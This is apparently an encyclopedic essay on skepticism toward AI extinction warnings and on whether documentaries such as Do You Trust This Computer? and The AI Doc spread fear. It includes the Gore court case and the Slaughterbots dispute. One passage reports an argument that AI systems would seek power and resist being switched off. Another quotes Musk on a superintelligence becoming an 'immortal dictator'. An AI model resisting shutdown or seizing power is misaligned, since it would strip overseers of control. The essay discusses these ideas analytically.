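# Public skepticism toward AI risk warnings and the charge that AI documentaries spread fear

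## Warnings about AI and the people who doubt them

Public skepticism toward AI risk warnings is the view that people who warn of disaster from artificial intelligence (AI) are exaggerating. The warnings come from researchers, heads of AI companies, campaigners and filmmakers. The doubters include linguists, computer scientists, investors, and people with no professional stake in AI who find the warnings hard to believe.

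Two people can watch the same documentary about AI and react differently. One leaves frightened because scientists who helped build the technology said on screen that it might kill everyone. The other is unmoved because the chatbot she uses at work makes mistakes and she has heard people predict the end of the world before. They disagree about whether machines far more capable than people are coming and whether the speakers are in any position to know, though they may agree about the damage AI does today.

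The first viewer fears existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The second may care more about present harms from AI, such as bias, fraud, job loss or harm to vulnerable users. Most accounts of existential risk involve systems more advanced than today's, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would match humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though researchers have no agreed test for it. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of those tasks.

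Some doubters think "superintelligence" is a confused idea. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that people who warn about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to people to machines. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. This seems a fair reply to the objection about quantity, since Alexander needs only a rough ordering. But it doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments, which take time however intelligent the experimenter is.

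Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, and in what tone, to influence how an audience understands it. If a researcher estimates a 10 percent chance of extinction, a filmmaker can use that number in the trailer or cite the 90 percent chance of avoiding it.

### What the warnings claim

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Bill Gates; a US congressman; and professors at Chinese universities. The organizers wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to let worried experts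 know how many others shared them.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders of Meta had not signed the statement. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and argued that it was "not too early" to build institutions against the later danger as well. Within hours, the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

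The sentence gives no probability or date for extinction and does not explain how it would happen, so someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can sign it alongside someone who expects the worst. This made it easy to sign, but it also let readers infer more than the signatories had agreed on. People tend to conflate the claims that catastrophe is possible, that it is likely, and that it is near.

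A warner can show that catastrophe is possible by describing one coherent route to it, but showing that it is likely is harder. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10 percent, and that Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" in a television interview. Hinton's own estimate is 10 to 20 percent. By these estimates, catastrophe is still less likely than not. Warners who call it likely usually mean that it is far too likely to accept, which is as much a judgment about which risks are worth taking as a forecast.

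*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes an old objection to such estimates from Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who argues that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of ifs and that one failure anywhere breaks the chain. For a single scenario, the arithmetic supports him. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 8 percent chance. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and prominent voice warning about AI risk, replies that there are countless routes to a dangerous system, including mistakes in design or training and deliberate construction by someone malicious. Ten independent routes at 8 percent each would give better than even odds of disaster. But the routes are not independent, since nearly all the ones that end in extinction require somebody to build a very capable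 machine first, so neither calculation should change anyone's estimate much.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they point out that an insurer can price car insurance from records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from a model of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither such records nor such a model, and their personal estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to treating 10 percent as a measurement, but it doesn't support an estimate of zero, because a confident low number would be just as unfounded.

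Timing is a separate question, and these warnings give timelines for different events. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a window of two to ten years for the start of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports alongside his 10 to 20 percent estimate. He was giving a deadline for legislation, which can fall long before the disaster it is supposed to prevent. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, came closer to dating the disaster itself when he wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he was describing catastrophe as possible and near, not as likely.

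People who warn about AI also don't have to claim that the danger is near. Yampolskiy argues that safety methods may take longer to develop than superintelligence itself, in which case even a distant danger is a reason to start now. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the outlook of many AI insiders into beliefs in imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of the world. He observes that each belief combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction while doubting the speed.

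The two viewers of the documentary rarely get the chance to do that. If the film presents all three claims together, the frightened viewer accepts all of them. The other viewer decides that nothing of the kind will happen by 2030, which may well be right, but also dismisses the possibility that it could happen later.

### What the doubters deny

People who warn about AI risk have written most of the existing classifications of doubts about it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) distinguish "denialists", who dismiss the danger and think the benefits far outweigh it, from "skeptics", who accept some danger but question its extent. This distinction is useful, but they also sort objections by the type of mistaken thinking involved, which assumes that the objections are wrong. Yampolskiy had earlier compared AI risk denial to climate denial, though he conceded in the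 same paper that superintelligent systems do not yet exist and so cannot be tested. That is a large difference from global warming, which is already happening. Sorting doubters by what they deny is fairer than sorting them by their supposed errors.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that both the companies selling AI and the critics inside the industry misunderstand the technology. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they and their co-authors described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) complain that filmmakers and their guests use "AI" to refer both to very different products and to "imaginary tech" that exists only in forecasts. When an interviewee says that AI can produce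 images "from scratch", they answer that these systems work only because companies built them from enormous collections of other people's pictures. Muldowney and Bender see environmental damage, exploited labor and racist output as the real story, and think talk of extinction draws attention away from it.

Skeptics are right that the industry oversells. In 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They noted that the "single prompt" had grown to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they also counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Companies can exaggerate what a strong product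 does, so overselling alone doesn't show that the technology is weak.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. They argue that a new method changes the economy only after somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and firms and laws adapt, and that each of these stages limits the pace. Electric power had yet to show up in productivity figures nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. The figure is old for this field, but the underlying point that having access to a tool is different from reorganizing work around it has held up better.

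In a 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a leap in capability does not refute their view. They also tell readers not to mistake them for AI skeptics. They reject the picture of a machine that escapes human control and remakes the world in a few years, and worry more about concentrated power, mass surveillance, entrenched discrimination and heavy job losses in particular occupations. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls existential risk that builds up gradually from damage of this general kind "accumulative", as opposed to "decisive". Narayanan and Kapoor think such damage is extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

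Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that technology spreads slowly works better for jobs than for weapons. They acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. On misuse, they rely instead on the premise that defenders can keep pace if governments invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) took up their question of whether AI is normal. By their account, he accepts their economics but rejects their optimism about safety. The AI Futures Project goes further and argues that AI self-improvement would make all their calculations about what AI cannot do moot. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks are outside the AI itself, so better design cannot remove them, though they grant in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong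 if self-improvement arrives. Some critics think they have already conceded too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about educational technology, objects even to the word "normal" from the pair, whose previous book was *AI Snake Oil*.

Accelerationists, who want society to develop AI as fast as possible, accept grand claims about the technology. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", a line that *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) quotes as typical of the genre. Andreessen also argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Because extinction would end AI's benefits, this argument also requires that the danger be small or that engineers be able to fix each problem as it appears. Parts of the industry hold some version of this view, but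 a person's employer is a poor guide to what they believe. Three years after Meta's leaders stayed off the list of signatories, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that humanity could lose control of it.

Bender and an accelerationist can both call the 2023 statement exaggerated, but for different reasons. Bender thinks the signatories credit machines with powers the machines lack. The accelerationist thinks the powers are real, or soon will be, and that the signatories have misjudged the consequences. On whether AI will soon do most scientific research, the accelerationist therefore agrees with the signatories. This is why Muldowney and Bender treat "doomers" (those who expect catastrophe) and "boosters" (those who expect great benefit) as two branches of the same hype. Both labels are informal and often hostile. Different evidence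 would also challenge each view. A run of genuine discoveries by AI would be awkward for Bender and welcome to Andreessen. A disaster caused by an AI system that its makers could not stop would be harder for the accelerationist to explain, since Bender could still blame the company for putting bad software in charge of something important.

Other people have read none of these writers and simply find the story implausible. They think machines that turn on their makers belong in films, and "Terminator-like fantasies" is one of the milder phrases in Yampolskiy's collection of insults from skeptics. This reasoning is weak. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that something hard to imagine can still happen, and Hendrycks similarly observed in 2023 that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Still, the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the startling claim, and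 the people giving these warnings cannot produce the machine they describe.

So ordinary viewers end up judging the speakers, and the advice they get from both camps is confusing because following all of it would leave them very few people to listen to. Yampolskiy warns against relying on most AI researchers because, he says, they know how to build systems but have not studied their safety. He compares them to experts on cement, who don't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. Bender objects to news coverage that treats people as experts because they work at AI companies and sets critics apart as skeptics.

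## What it means to call a warning fear-mongering

A viewer who calls an AI documentary fear-mongering is accusing its makers as well as disagreeing with them about AI. Fear-mongering means knowingly or carelessly arousing more fear than the evidence supports, usually for some gain. The accusation also tends to imply that the makers use fear in place of evidence.

Each of these can be true without the others. An engineer who misreads her data may tell a town that its dam is about to fail. She overstates the danger, but she believes what she says, shows her calculations and earns nothing from the warning. A newsreader who repeats a flood agency's measurements without caring whether they are right is careless even if the river does rise. A teacher who shows children a film of a boy dying on a railway line, with no figures, uses fear in place of evidence, but trains do kill children who play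 on the tracks. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits when people worry about house fires, but those fires are still deadly. The one exception is that a speaker can't knowingly overstate a danger without overstating it.

The definition requires only two of the four: the warning overstates the danger, and the person giving it knows this or is careless about whether it is true. Gain is a common motive but not a required one, and proof that someone profits from frightening people about AI would not show how large the danger is.

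This also distinguishes fear-mongering from related concepts. The engineer with the dam made an honest error. A speaker can use a sensational style for true claims or false ones. Hype means overstating what a technology can do, and it may be hopeful, as when someone promises that AI will cure every disease by 2030. Someone can also spread unfounded fear without hype, by describing a technology's powers accurately but exaggerating the chance that anyone will misuse them. Even intense alarm is justified when the evidence supports it.

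A filmmaker who sets a true warning to frightening music is being sensational, but usually no worse. It becomes fear-mongering if the filmmaker knows the music will make a remote danger feel close, or doesn't bother to ask whether it will. Nobody can measure how much fear a piece of evidence supports. The practical test is therefore whether the evidence supports what a reasonable viewer comes away believing about how likely the harm is, how bad, and how soon, and a film can fail it even if every statement in it is true.

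Suppose a scientist calmly tells viewers that a common food additive will kill a million people, and he is wrong. Viewers cannot tell from his tone whether he invented the figure, which would be fear-mongering, or relied in good faith on a laboratory's bad data, which would be a mistake.

The last case is a forecaster who warns of a 5 percent chance of disaster, after which nothing happens. She expected nothing to happen nineteen times out of twenty, so the outcome is weak evidence against her, though people will say she cried wolf. If a rival had put the chance at 0.1 percent, and an onlooker had thought the two equally likely to be right, the onlooker's confidence in her should fall only from 50 percent to about 49. Even if her estimates were sound, she would have to give 59 such warnings about unrelated dangers before the chance of seeing no disasters fell below 5 percent. A fair judgment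 of her warning depends on whether she had good grounds for the number when she gave it, and whether her audience heard "5 percent" or "we are all going to die".

### A judge checks *An Inconvenient Truth*

In 2007 the British government decided to send *An Inconvenient Truth*, the film in which Al Gore warns about climate change, to every state secondary school in England. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons, went to court to stop it. English law forbids schools to promote "partisan political views" and requires them to present political issues in a balanced way. In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills* (2007), Mr Justice Burton therefore checked the film against Dimmock's list of alleged errors.

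Burton could judge Gore's claims against an agreed standard, because Dimmock's barrister accepted that the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, represented the scientific consensus. Gore's main claims were consistent with that report. They were that the planet is warming, human emissions are the main cause, the consequences will be serious if nobody acts, and people can do something about it. Burton agreed with the government's expert witness that Gore's account of causes and likely effects was "broadly accurate". He then listed nine departures from the consensus, but kept the word "errors" in quotation marks because the hearing was held to decide what schools may teach, not to settle the science.

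Four of the nine claims were about what global warming had caused. Gore blamed it for the shrinking snows of Kilimanjaro, the drying of Lake Chad and Hurricane Katrina, but the evidence could not establish any of these links. He also blamed it, along with "other factors", for coral bleaching, but scientists had trouble separating the effect of warming from those of overfishing and pollution. Burton found no evidence for Gore's claim that Pacific islanders had evacuated to New Zealand. Gore also cited a study of polar bears drowning on long swims in search of ice, but the only study either side could find reported four bears drowned in a storm. He said two graphs covering 650,000 years showed an exact fit between carbon dioxide and temperature, which was more than the graphs could establish. He also suggested that melting ice might shut down the ocean circulation that warms western Europe,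 which the IPCC thought very unlikely.

Burton used his harshest language about the scene on sea level, which he called "distinctly alarmist". Gore shows the sea covering parts of Florida, Shanghai and Manhattan, including the site of the World Trade Center memorial, after a rise of about seven metres. Both sides agreed that melting Greenland's ice would release that much water, but only over millennia. Burton also wrote that some of Gore's errors arose "in the context of alarmism and exaggeration in support of his political thesis".

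Gore's statement in that scene begins with "if" and gives no date. It is literally true, but viewers wrongly infer that the event it describes could happen soon. This is a clear real-life example of a speaker raising more fear than the evidence supports while saying almost nothing false.

The charge of fear-mongering seems wrong for Gore's film as a whole. Burton found that Gore overstated particular dangers, but also that the film was "substantially founded upon scientific research and fact", so it did not use fear in place of evidence. Burton made no finding about what Gore knew, and Gore had finished the film before the IPCC published the report Burton judged it against. The charge has some force against the sea-level scene, since Gore had studied the subject for years and could have mentioned the timescale.

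Burton let schools show the film once the government had agreed to send teachers printed guidance on all nine points. He said there would have been a breach of the law without that change. According to the new note on sea level, a seven-metre rise would take millennia, but the IPCC expected floods to hit many millions more people every year by the 2080s, so the corrected warning was still alarming. Burton also found that balance did not require equal time for the other side. He observed that a teacher need not give much room to the theory that the moon is made of green cheese, and took "balanced" to mean "fair and dispassionate".

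*Al Gore's inconvenient judgment* (The Times, 2007) described the ruling less carefully, saying the film was "littered with nine inconvenient untruths". The number was right, but "untruths" suggests lying, which Burton had not found. A lawyer writing on the blog Head of Legal instead criticized the judgment itself, calling it "micromanagement" of teaching and "slack in its legal reasoning". Another limit of Burton's method is that he measured the film's distance from a consensus, so he would also have counted claims that were ahead of the consensus as errors.

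### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

The dispute over *Slaughterbots* began ten years later, and there was no agreed report on its subject because nobody had yet used weapons in the way the film imagined. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released the eight-minute drama in November 2017 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the film, a smiling chief executive shows off palm-sized drones that recognize a face, fly to the forehead and detonate. Unknown attackers then use them to kill members of Congress and student activists. Russell appears at the end to say that the film shows what would result from combining and shrinking technologies that already exist.

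Russell (2022) recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he gave dozens of presentations, several of them at the United Nations, and led a delegation of scientists to the White House before concluding that this was not enough. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he said that he had written a one-page treatment for the film, that not much of it survived, and that the chief executive's sales pitch was the production company's idea. That pitch, the film's scariest device, therefore came from professionals in drama, but the campaign had presented evidence to governments long before it turned to film.

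Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, replied in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that December. He had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (Crowder, 2018, *Don't fear the robopocalypse*). In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), he wrote that the video "works great" as propaganda and "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He granted that the technology exists but objected that the story also needs four assumptions, which he rated from questionable to "completely fanciful". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), a commentary by an engineer who wants military AI to go ahead, quotes the list: governments will mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defense exists, governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists,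 and terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered in January 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces much of their reply.

They pointed out that a manufacturer was already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, and that it came with a launcher for several at once. They also cited a 2016 test in which three fighter jets released 103 micro-drones that flew as a swarm. They admitted that the Switchblade still needed a radio link and that the swarm was unarmed. Their deeper argument was that a weapon needing no human supervisor lets a few people launch as many as they can buy, which makes it a potential weapon of mass destruction whatever its designers intended. That is a good argument about what governments could build, but Scharre doubted that they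 would choose to build such a weapon to massacre civilians. The example of a drone made for soldiers on a battlefield only partly answers him.

The two sides were furthest apart on defense. Scharre said that every military technology has a countermeasure and that chicken wire would stop the drones in the film. Russell and his co-authors replied that in the Blitz, British countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective after nine months and 40,000 German bomber sorties. The comparison shows that defenses can lag badly behind a new weapon, though not that they always will. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Scharre added jamming, microwaves, nets and bullets, and argued that a growing threat gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures. The Modern War Institute at West Point published a more cautious assessment, in which the harm depends heavily on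 context because states might hang nets everywhere and attackers might switch to chemical weapons. Scharre was right on this point, and the film's line "We can't defend ourselves!" is an overstatement, although protecting a whole city cheaply and in time would be hard.

The sides agreed more about terrorists than their titles suggest. Scharre thought that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude weapons, and he argued against a ban on the grounds that a treaty would not affect them. Russell was concerned about factory-made weapons in huge numbers. He and his co-authors guessed that these would cost less than AK-47s, and that the Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion could have bought millions of them on a black market. Russell told Breaking Defense that a ban would stop companies from producing swarms openly, and that inspectors could look for secret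 factories.

Scharre's doubt about coordinated attacks mostly depends on the earlier disagreement over whether anyone will mass-produce such weapons and whether terrorists could get them. The two sides were guessing about both questions. Terrorists struggle to coordinate thousands of fighters, but software would coordinate a drone swarm, so a large attack would be fanciful only if they couldn't get the drones in bulk.

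Later events have not settled whether warnings about autonomous drones were fear-mongering. Felix Choussat (2026) explains that combat drones still rely on human pilots, largely because software has trouble telling friend from enemy among decoys and camouflage. But he argues that killing indiscriminately is easier for software, so the continued use of pilots is weak evidence that civilians are safe from autonomous drones.

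Judged by the four assertions, *Slaughterbots* overstated the helplessness of defenders and may have overstated the rest. Its makers used fear to get attention, and they gained publicity for a treaty they wanted. It is harder to call them careless, because within weeks they defended their premises one by one in an engineering magazine.

### Facebook answers *The Social Dilemma*

Scharre had a professional interest in weapons policy, but Facebook was responding to a film that criticized its own industry. In *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary Netflix released in 2020, former technology insiders criticize the industry they left. A critic quoted in InsideHook's *Facebook Issues Response to Documentary "The Social Dilemma"* said the film's message was that algorithms designed to hold our attention are manipulating and even "rewiring" our brains. In early October, Facebook published a seven-point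 rebuttal accusing the film of sensationalism, according to a Bloomberg report in ThePrint (2020).

An interested party can still be right, so it makes sense to sort its points by whether anyone could check them. Facebook's *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020) contains a fair number of factual claims. The company said a 2018 change to its News Feed cut use by 50 million hours a day. It said it had removed more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts, worked with more than 70 fact-checking partners, and kept political ads in a public library for seven years. It also reported removing over 22 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020, 94 percent of which it had found before any user complained.

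These figures are more specific than most of what such statements contain, but several bear on a slightly different question from the one the film raised. The 94 percent is a share of what Facebook removed, not a measure of how much hate speech stayed up. Removals had more than doubled from 9.6 million the quarter before, which could mean better detection, more hate speech, or both. Facebook gave no total to compare with the 50 million hours, but the figure does show that the company once accepted a fall in use, which counts against the crudest version of the film's case. Facebook also said that polarizing news was a "tiny percentage" of what most people saw, but only Facebook had the data to test that claim.

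Facebook's other points described its intentions. It said that it builds products "to create value, not to be addictive", that it doesn't want hate speech, and that its News Feed teams have no incentive to increase the time people spend. These statements could all be sincere even if people can't put the product down. The film's director, Jeff Orlowski, had anticipated the argument over the word "addiction". In TheWrap's *Facebook Criticizes Netflix Doc 'The Social Dilemma' for 'Distorted View'*, he says that the word is "not the point", because the companies designed the apps to bring people back.

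Facebook's best complaint was one that viewers of the film can check. It said the filmmakers had included no current employees and no experts who disagreed with them, and had ignored what the companies were already doing about the problems.

But Facebook also did not say what its research teams studying its effect on people's well-being had found, though it mentioned that it had such teams. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, a 2019 internal presentation about Instagram, which Facebook owns, included the sentence "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." A March 2020 presentation, also from before the rebuttal, reported that 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

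In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta (formerly Facebook) and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and it set damages at $6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed and maintains that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. One verdict about one person doesn't prove that algorithms rewire brains, and the internal surveys are weak evidence of cause because they recorded what girls said about themselves. Still, this evidence counts more against the phrase "not to be addictive" than against the film's claim that the companies design their products to hold people's attention.

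### Questions for the viewer

Even without a judge's ruling or a leaked presentation, a viewer can ask which of a film's claims can be checked. A named study, date or place is a good sign because it gives critics something specific to test, as Gore's claim about polar bears did. The claims worth checking are the ones the conclusion depends on, and these are often not the easiest to disprove. Gore's main argument would survive if all nine of his errors were removed. If the film is a drama, the viewer has to work out what would need to be true for the story to happen, as Scharre did.

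She can also ask what probability the speakers give, and by what date. "Could" can mean anything from one chance in a million to near certainty, and "if Greenland melted" can refer to any time over several thousand years. When an interviewee does give a number, it helps to know whether it is his own guess and whether it applies to the next decade or to all of history.

A film doesn't owe every opponent equal time, but if people who study the danger disagree about it, the film should let at least one skeptic among them explain why. It is a bad sign when the only opponents on screen are portrayed as fools or villains. Dimmock's barrister listed the "demonisation of opponents" as a mark of a one-sided film, and Burton thought his list useful.

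The filmmakers' omissions are the hardest thing to judge, because viewers may not know enough to notice them. The quickest remedy is to read the harshest informed criticism they can find, and then ask what the critic left out too.

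## The charge against documentaries about AI

In Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, released in April 2018, Elon Musk warns, "We have five years." The critic MaryAnn, in *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*, took him to mean five years until computers exceed human abilities and escape human control. Neither had happened when the five years ended in 2023. Viewers could have agreed with Musk about where AI was heading while doubting his timeline, but Paine gave them little help with that. MaryAnn noted that he left out Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who thought Musk was wrong.

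Another of Musk's warnings had no deadline. Fortune (2018) reported him saying that whoever develops "godlike digital super-intelligence" could end up ruling everyone as "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape". Such a takeover would be so bad because, unlike past tyrants, this dictator would never die. But he didn't say there how likely this was, much as Gore showed Manhattan flooded without saying when it would happen.

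Musk also paid for the public to stream the film. Digital Trends (2018) quotes his announcement that it would be free worldwide for a weekend, and Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018) repeats his claim of 5 million views in 36 hours. In a review titled "I'm afraid for the future of the human race now" on IMDb's *Do You Trust This Computer?* page, a viewer who found the film through Musk's Twitter account wrote that the people in it mostly attested to its quality. Reviewers are self-selected, so this comment isn't evidence about audiences in general, but it does show how someone can come away frightened by judging the speakers rather than their claims.

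Professional reviewers mostly objected that the film was shallow. Anderson (2018), in *From the Laptop Down*, lists 26 people on screen, including Russell and Tegmark from the *Slaughterbots* dispute. The film lasts 78 minutes, which allows an average of at most three minutes each. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018) calls it "engaging and alarming" but not deep. Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* criticizes Paine for being too easy on company founders. He showed one of them teaching first graders how her software reads smiles and frowns, without mentioning that her company was developing it to target advertising. That reviewer accepted that the danger was real and wanted Paine to ask the people creating it what they were doing to prevent it.

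The criticism closest to a charge of fear-mongering concerned Paine's technique. A filmmaker writing in The Critical Movie Critics' *Movie Review* complained that loud, overdramatic music runs under two-thirds of the film. Paine also cut in scenes from old science fiction, which the reviewer in The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, “Do You Trust This Computer?”* thought might be a way to avoid specifics. A clip of a murderous robot shows only what a screenwriter imagined, but viewers who see it between two scientists may give it some of the scientists' authority. Together with Musk's unchallenged deadline, these techniques made the danger seem closer than anyone in 2018 had grounds to say. Paine himself was more measured in *Director's Statement* (2018), where he wrote that whether people can curb harmful AI "remains to be seen".

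### A film about AI and a baby

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Its directors are Charlie Tyrell and Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*. An "apocaloptimist" takes the dangers of AI seriously but remains hopeful. In the film, Roher's wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, is expecting their first child, and he fears the world the child will grow up in. So he invites experts to his studio and asks them, among other things, whether they would have a child now. The team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people, and Roher then interviewed more than 40 (Silverstein, 2026, *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*).

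The film begins with people who fear catastrophe, including Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the industry, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies keep trying to build it. In *Movie Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also worries about extinction, sets out their case as the film presents it. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, explains that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. A machine told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is off. He adds that a superintelligence could harm us without hating us, just as a road builder might destroy an anthill that is in the way. So the first part of the film does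 contain an argument, though a simple one. As far as Mowshowitz remembers, nobody on screen uses the word "alignment", the field's term for giving a system the goals its makers intend.

Lindy then worries that her husband has become too gloomy and asks him to find some hope. He turns to optimists, such as Guillaume Verdon, an accelerationist who founded the AI company Extropic, and Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. They describe a future of cheap personal medicine and plenty for everyone, and nearly all of them call this the best time in history to have a child. A middle group that includes Bender, Gebru and the journalist Karen Hao then talks about faked videos, inequality and the badly paid workers who process data for AI companies. Finally, Roher interviews three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg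 of Meta declined, and Musk agreed but never appeared. The film ends with a call to action and a code viewers can scan to reach a campaign website.

Muldowney and Bender noticed that many clips in the third part of the film come from interviews Roher had already used. He therefore didn't meet these people in the order he shows them. Most documentary editors rearrange their footage, but Roher presents the sequence as a record of how he changed his mind, so the rearrangement matters more here than in a film that makes no such claim.

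The coming child connects the parts of the film, but Roher's question about having children is a poor way to find out how dangerous AI is. Viewers may take a refusal to have a baby now as an estimate of the risk, though the answer also depends on whether the speaker thinks a short life is worth having. Yudkowsky says he won't have a child in these circumstances. Mowshowitz is also worried about extinction, but he sides with the optimists on having babies because he thinks children are better off with whatever time they get than with none. Altman says he isn't scared and is "expecting in March". Viewers learn from this how Altman feels, but not much about whether his products are safe.

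The film made about $1.3 million at the box office. At about $12 a ticket, roughly 100,000 people saw it in cinemas, far fewer than the number of views Musk claimed for Paine's film. Streaming began on 14 April, and the film was on Netflix by October. Richard (2026), a blogger in Sydney, watched it there and found it "a little disappointing" in *Apocaloptimism, is that even a word?*.

Most critics were kinder to the film. In an earlier reading of Rotten Tomatoes' *The AI Doc* page, 89 percent of 53 critics' reviews and 87 percent of verified audience ratings were favorable. By October 2026, the critics' figure was 86 percent of 57. Even mildly favorable reviews count toward these percentages, and the critics' average score was a more modest 7.4 out of 10. One admirer, Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, thought the best thing about the film was that it tried to start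 a conversation rather than push a conclusion.

### What the critics objected to

Bender appears in the film and is among its harshest critics. She agreed to an interview because she thought Roher wanted to help his audience make sense of the debate. At the screening she attended, a festival programmer praised the film's "informational integrity", and Muldowney and Bender say it is hard to imagine a less accurate description. They object that Roher let grand claims go unchallenged, whoever made them. One speaker told him that AI can "uncover the patterns of the entire universe and everything in it", and he included the claim without comment. Their complaint about hype applies to the cheerful half of the film as much as to the frightening half.

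Charles Pulliam-Moore made a similar complaint in The Verge, a technology magazine. *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece* (Pulliam-Moore, 2026) explicitly calls the opening interviews "fearmongering doomerism" and describes such talk as a form of advertising for AI companies. When one interviewee predicts a robot uprising, Roher and Tyrell cut to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, the same trick Paine used. When Roher asks whether an apocalypse is coming, the answers are often versions of "maybe" and "probably". Like "could", these words don't give viewers a probability. But Pulliam-Moore's main objection is that neither the pessimists nor the optimists faced enough questions, which made the first half feel like an overlong advertisement. He preferred the later interviews with journalists and whistleblowers.

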